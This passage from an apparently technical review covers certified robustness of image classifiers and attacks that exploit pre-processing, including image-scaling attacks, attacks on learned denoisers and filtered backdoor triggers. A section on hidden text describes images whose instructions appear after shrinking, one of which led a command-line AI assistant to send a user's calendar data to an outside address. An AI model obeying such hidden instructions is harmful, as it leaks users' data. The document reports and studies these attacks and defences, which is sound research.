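| Added noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
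|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros in the table result from the limited number of noisy copies. With 10,000 copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 in the first row and 1.6 in the second. An engineer has to choose one row in advance, and choosing one that certifies any images at a radius of 2 lowers clean accuracy by almost 29 points.

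At a radius of 0.5, the best earlier method had reached 57%. At a radius of 3.0, several classifiers trained on noisy images and used without a denoiser did better than the diffusion model, reaching 20% to 23%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that very noisy pictures lead the model to draw features of the wrong class.

More elaborate denoising can move clean and certified accuracy in opposite directions. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes a method that runs several guided steps and still gives a certificate. Taking five votes instead of one raised its certified accuracy but lowered its clean accuracy. Voting makes the more likely label win more often, whether or not it is correct. If independent runs are each right 90% of the time, a majority of five is right 99% of the time, but with two labels and runs that are right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the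 time.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The denoiser's output equals the clean picture plus the noise level σ times the error in its estimate of the noise, so stronger noise makes the output less like the pictures the classifier trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, retrained the classifier to tolerate these errors. For each training picture, they drew random noise, adjusted it in the direction that most misled the classifier after denoising, and trained the classifier on the result.

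In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used a second network to choose σ for each image. An attacker could alter the image to change that choice, so they smoothed the second network as well, with its own noise and its own vote, and certified a radius within which σ stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this one and the classifier's. They also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

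The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. In every row except the last, each figure uses the σ that works best at that radius, so no single system achieves all the figures in the row.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 33 | 14 | not given | not given |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
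| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 (one system) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | not given |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so each of their figures could be off by about 9 points. Part of the gain comes from retraining in general. When they retrained the classifier on ordinary denoised pictures, as Carlini and colleagues had done on CIFAR-10, it reached 68%, 59%, 39% and 22%. Their method added 1 to 7 points to those figures. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, it added about 4 to 6 points at radii from 0.5 to 1.

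Sun and colleagues' system chooses σ for each image. With σ fixed at 0.5, their version of the diffusion method certified 64.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, but none at 2.0. Their system's results were about 4 points lower at the smaller radii and 17 points higher at 2.0.

Methods without a denoiser sometimes do better. Hedayatnia and colleagues list several that train the classifier directly on noisy images and get better results at small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) instead uses regularities in a trained network's internal representations. It reports 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, compared with 65.5% for Carlini and colleagues' best version. On ImageNet the diffusion method did better, but it took 9 to 12 times as long.

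### Deleting pixels at random

Gaussian noise suits attacks with an L2 budget. For attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) proposes deleting pixels instead. The method keeps k of an image's d pixels, chosen at random, marks the rest as missing, and classifies the result. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the majority vote.

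If an attacker alters ρ pixels, the chance that a random selection misses all of them is

$$\frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

For an MNIST digit with d = 784, k = 45 and ρ = 8, this is about 0.62. In those 62% of selections, the classifier receives the same input from the altered image as from the original, so it gives the same answer. The attack can change the votes only in the other 38%. A label with more than 88% of the votes on the original image (50% + 38%) therefore keeps its majority whatever the attacker does to the eight pixels.

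Keeping more pixels makes each copy easier to classify but also more likely to include an altered pixel. With k = 100, an attacker who alters eight pixels could influence two thirds of the selections, so no vote would be large enough to certify the result. At this setting, a vote can certify the result against at most five altered pixels.

| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack (%) | Median certified pixels |
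|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7 | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.8 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3 | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0 | 16 |

Without this defence, comparable networks reach 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet. On MNIST, the best attack that Levine and Feizi tried had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an unprotected network. The true median for the defended system lies between the lower bound of 8 that they proved and 31.

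The method needs no denoiser, because the classifier trains on images with missing pixels, but the input must show which pixels are missing. Another method replaced them with random values, and its median certificates covered changes to only 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour value on ImageNet. Random-valued impulse noise causes the same difficulty for median filters.

Later work removed the randomness. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes a method by Hammoudeh and Lowd that divides the pixels into fixed groups and has the classifier cast one vote per group. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so altering it can change only one vote. If 25 groups vote 20 to 5, the majority after seven pixels are altered is still at least 13 to 12, and this guarantee has no statistical uncertainty.

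### How far the guarantees reach

Within an L2 radius of 1, an attacker can change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255 each. Brightening a whole ImageNet picture by one level makes a change of length 1.5, which exceeds the radius of 1.16 in the worked example. The common L-infinity budget of 4 levels allows changes of length up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet tables.

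A guarantee for one budget also doesn't carry over usefully to another. Levine and Feizi's certificate covers any change to eight pixels, but not a change of one level to every pixel in the image. Salman and colleagues say their approach extends to other measures if the defender adds a different kind of noise, such as uniform noise for the sum of absolute changes, and trains the denoiser on it.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 small CIFAR-10 images a second on a fast graphics processor, so 100,000 copies of one image take about two minutes. Choosing σ for each image adds about 60% to the time. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also says that memory and computing time limit the size of the models anyone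 can certify.

Predicting a label without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per picture, although it abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker may be able to make the system abstain even where the guarantee holds. In the earlier example, a change of length 1.1 is inside the radius but can cut the leading label's share to 55%, which a sample of 100 copies cannot reliably distinguish from a tie.

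*RRISE* (2026) describes the sampling as an obstacle for systems that must respond quickly, and notes that methods that use fewer copies on easy images still have to run the classifier many times. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the certification runs with a single run of a model that predicts the outcome. In one test, this reduced the total from 2,000 runs to 51, of which 50 were for the label. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it limits the average error rate over many inputs but does not rule out an error on the particular image an attacker has chosen.

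## Weaknesses that pre-processing adds

A pre-processing step can cause errors that the classifier would not make without it. Shrinking a picture to the size a network accepts is one of the most common steps, and it lets an attacker show a person one picture and give the network another. Learned denoisers can return badly wrong pictures, and every filter changes images that nobody has attacked.

### Two pictures in one file

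Many image networks accept only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so a program shrinks larger pictures first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies pixels at regular intervals. When it shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it copies one pixel in sixteen. Suppose an area has the value 200 and an attacker changes only the pixels that will be copied to 20. The area still averages 189, so a person sees light grey, perhaps with a faint grain, but the network receives a uniform area of 20, which is almost black.

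Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed that an attacker can hide a complete second picture in this way. In their main example, people see a sheep and the network receives a wolf. A more robust network would not help, because "wolf" is the correct label for the picture it received. The attack worked on the default scaling methods of the popular software frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch.

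The attack also worked on image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. Xiao and colleagues first had to identify the services' scaling methods by sending up to 150 test pictures. They then hid a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things. The services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every picture a sheep or a goat.

Other steps that discard much of their input, such as Xu and colleagues' rounding to one bit, can have the same flaw.

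### The scaling kernel and its repairs

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the problem to two numbers. To calculate each pixel of the small picture, a scaling method takes a weighted average over a window of the large one, called the kernel, and then moves the kernel by a fixed step. The step β is the ratio of the two pictures' widths. If the kernel is k pixels wide, the share of pixels that influence the result is at most

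$$r\le\left(\frac{k}{\beta}\right)^2$$

In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the kernel for bilinear scaling is always 2 pixels wide. Shrinking a picture from 1,120 pixels on each side to 224 gives a scaling ratio, β, of 5, so at least 84% of the original pixels have no influence on the result. An attacker can raise that share by submitting a larger picture. In one test, 36 people missed most of the hidden pictures once β exceeded 5.

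One remedy is to widen the kernel along with the step, so that every pixel affects the result. The Pillow library does this for bilinear and bicubic scaling, and the participants always spotted pictures hidden to attack those two methods. Area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block, would return 189 in the example above. Quiring and colleagues could still force a chosen label through area scaling, but only by overwriting most of the visible picture. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) also reports that smoothing during shrinking stopped the attacks it covered, but reduced performance by a couple of per cent.

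Averaging leaves traces of the attack in the small picture, and these sometimes cause a wrong label. Quiring and colleagues therefore also proposed a selective median filter. It finds the pixels that the scaling method will read and replaces each with the median of the pixels in a surrounding window 2β pixels wide, excluding any others that the method will read. In the example, this restores the value 200.

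The median filter recovered the original label for at least 99.6% of attacked pictures and changed the label for about 1% of ordinary ones. A faster version picks a random pixel from the window instead of the median, but it kept the label for only 89% to 98% of ordinary pictures. An attacker had to change about 40% of the pixels in each window to get a whole hidden picture past the median filter, and people usually noticed these changes.

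Quiring and colleagues described their defence as preventing all possible variants of the attack. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* tested it against an attacker who hides an ordinary adversarial perturbation instead of a whole picture, so each pixel of the scaled-down image has to change only slightly. A median is easy to move by a small amount, though it is hard to move far. Suppose a window holds the values 50, 52, 53, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63 and 90. Raising the mean by 3 requires changes totalling 27 levels. Raising the median by 3, from 58 to 61, requires only 4, because the attacker can change just the 58 and the 60 to 61.

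The test used ImageNet pictures 672 pixels wide, which the system shrank to 224. The attacker saw only the final label and could submit 20,000 queries per picture. The table gives success rates at the same typical change per pixel.

| System under attack | Attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 53 |
| Shrinking, then classifier | 90 |
| Median filter, shrinking, classifier; attack not adapted to the median | 34 |
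| The same system; attack adapted to the median | 67 |

The filtered system looks safer than the classifier alone under the unadapted attack, but the adapted attack shows that the filter removed only part of the weakness that shrinking the images had added. Three methods for detecting scaling attacks also missed these small changes.

Only the random filter prevented the attacker from gaining anything from the shrinking step. On average it gives every pixel in the window equal weight, as area scaling does, so there are no especially influential pixels in which to hide a change. However, it also changes more labels on ordinary pictures than the other filter does.

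Later detectors do better against the original attack. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection when an attacker replaces the entire scaled-down image, even if the attacker adapts to the detector. It also reports strong results when the attacker replaces only a small part of the image.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

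A hidden picture can also contain written instructions. Many AI assistants shrink uploaded pictures before passing them to a model that can read text. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures whose text becomes readable only after shrinking. In one test, such a picture caused Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, to send data from the user's calendar to an outside email address. The user could not see the shrunken picture, and the settings let the assistant use connected tools without asking. Similar pictures worked on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on a phone and Genspark, among others.

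Trail of Bits advises against relying on the least vulnerable scaling method. It recommends limiting upload size instead of shrinking images, and showing users exactly what the model receives. Its main recommendation is to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action, a protection that does not depend on finding the hidden text.

Attacks have since improved. *Chameleon* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the picture in response to the model's answers. It succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for pictures fixed in advance. The Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) extends the idea to other processing steps, including dithering and audio transformations.

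These attacks exploit how a scaling method weights pixels, but hidden text does not always need such a flaw. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to work words into busy textures such as foliage or woven cloth. An attack succeeded if a model did not report the words at a width of 512 pixels but did at a smaller width. Across four commercial models, attacks succeeded on average 59% of the time at 64 pixels, 18% at 128 and 7% at 224, so the effect depends on very strong shrinking. When the pictures appeared on web pages, two AI agents took actions that served the attacker in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for the baseline.

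Filters did not help in a separate test at 64 pixels. The attack succeeded on 68% of pictures without a defence and on 67% to 69% after a 3×3 median filter, a slight blur, area scaling, or JPEG compression followed by area scaling. These defences all preserve coarse patterns of light and dark, and the words must be part of those patterns to survive such strong shrinking.

Comparing what a model reads in the same picture at several sizes worked better. It cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%, and from 43% to 15% when the attacker had adapted to it once. The check rejected none of the 70 ordinary pictures in the main test, but it requires the model to read each picture ten times.

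### Denoisers that return the wrong picture

A learned denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can target its output even when no classifier follows. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, did this to DnCNN, the network that subtracts its own estimate of the noise. Given a clean picture x and a noisy version y, they searched for the small change δ that makes the denoised result as wrong as possible:

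$$\max_{\delta}\;\lVert D(y+\delta)-x\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho\ \text{ and }\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\delta_i=0$$

Here m is the number of pixel values. The second condition excludes an overall change in brightness, which does not look like noise. They also reduced the random noise so that the noise and the attack together stayed within the range DnCNN was trained on.

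On 68 grey-scale photographs with Gaussian noise of 15 levels out of 255, DnCNN reached a PSNR of 31.7 dB. When an attack supplied up to 7 of those 15 levels, the PSNR fell to 26.1 dB, which makes the squared error 3.6 times as large. The attacked pictures were at 24.6 dB or more before denoising, so DnCNN improved them by at most 1.5 dB, compared with 7.1 dB for ordinary noise. In one example, it left noise on a roof and drew false contours in the sky. Such errors in a restored scan could mislead a doctor as easily as they could mislead a program.

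Yan and colleagues then trained the denoiser on attacked pictures alongside ordinary noisy ones. Its PSNR under attack rose to 27.3 dB, recovering less than a quarter of the loss, and its PSNR on ordinary Gaussian noise fell by 0.3 dB. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (2023) reports a fuller recovery, with the loss falling from 0.8 to 0.1 dB, but its attack had done much less damage. The paper also found that pictures computed to mislead one denoiser can mislead others, so an attacker may not need to know which denoiser a system uses.

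The training helped far more with real camera noise. On SIDD smartphone pictures, it raised the PSNR from 27.2 to 33.4 dB, although the network had not been trained on real noise. A network trained on real noisy pictures from SIDD reached 33.5 dB. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to the search for the worst change, which exposes the network to many kinds of error besides Gaussian noise.

### Backdoor triggers behind a filter

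In a backdoor attack, someone adds a faint pattern, the trigger, to a few training pictures. The trained network works normally unless a picture contains the trigger, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose. Shrinking the pictures can help conceal the trigger. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes how a trigger can appear only in the small versions, so a person who inspects the full-size training pictures may see nothing wrong. Filtering, however, can remove a trigger.

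*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger that makes neighbouring pixels alternately 10 levels lighter and 10 levels darker. After training with the trigger in 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, the network gave the attacker's label to 95.7% of test pictures that carried it. A 5×5 mean filter cut this to 1.2%. In each 5×5 window, 13 pixels shift one way and 12 the other, so averaging leaves 1/25 of the pattern, or 0.4 levels. A 3×3 filter leaves 1/9 of it, and the trigger still worked on 65% of the pictures.

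Yang and colleagues next tried a coarser pattern that alternates in blocks of 2×2 pixels, and put it in 100 training pictures instead of 20. With the 5×5 mean filter in place, this version worked on 15% of pictures at the original strength and on 73% at double strength.

The mean filter leaves 1/25 of the coarser pattern, the same fraction as for the fine one. The extra training pictures probably explain part of the difference, and the network may also detect a coarser pattern more easily. A Gaussian blur weakens the fine pattern more than the coarse one. The middle of the three blurs tested leaves about 1% of the fine pattern but 20% of the coarse one. At the original strength, the fine trigger worked on fewer than 1% of pictures after this blur, and the coarse one on 71%.

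Even a defender who knew the exact fine pattern and subtracted it from every picture only halved the attack's success rate, to 50%. Doubling the trigger's strength raised it to 89%.

### Costs without an attacker

The 5×5 mean filter lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from about 94% to 88%. On larger pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, the same filter lowered accuracy by about 2 points, probably because five pixels cover a smaller part of each object. If one CIFAR-10 picture in 1,000 carried the fine trigger, the filter would prevent about one error per 1,000 pictures and add about 58. It could still be worth using if an error caused by the attacker would do far more harm than an ordinary one.

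Accuracy can also fall when a network runs on images that were pre-processed differently from its training images. For example, a picture of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, can be scaled to a quarter of its width. Nearest-neighbour scaling gives solid black or solid white, depending on which columns it reads, while area scaling gives an even grey. A network trained with one method and run with the other therefore receives unfamiliar pictures from the same files. Trail of Bits notes that common libraries implement methods of the same name with different smoothing and alignment, and that bugs in them have harmed model performance.

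A denoiser can create the same mismatch if the classifier was trained on unfiltered photographs. Training the classifier on denoised photographs reduces the mismatch, but the classifier then depends on that denoiser. An engineer who replaces the denoiser or updates the scaling library has to test the classifier again, and may have to retrain it.
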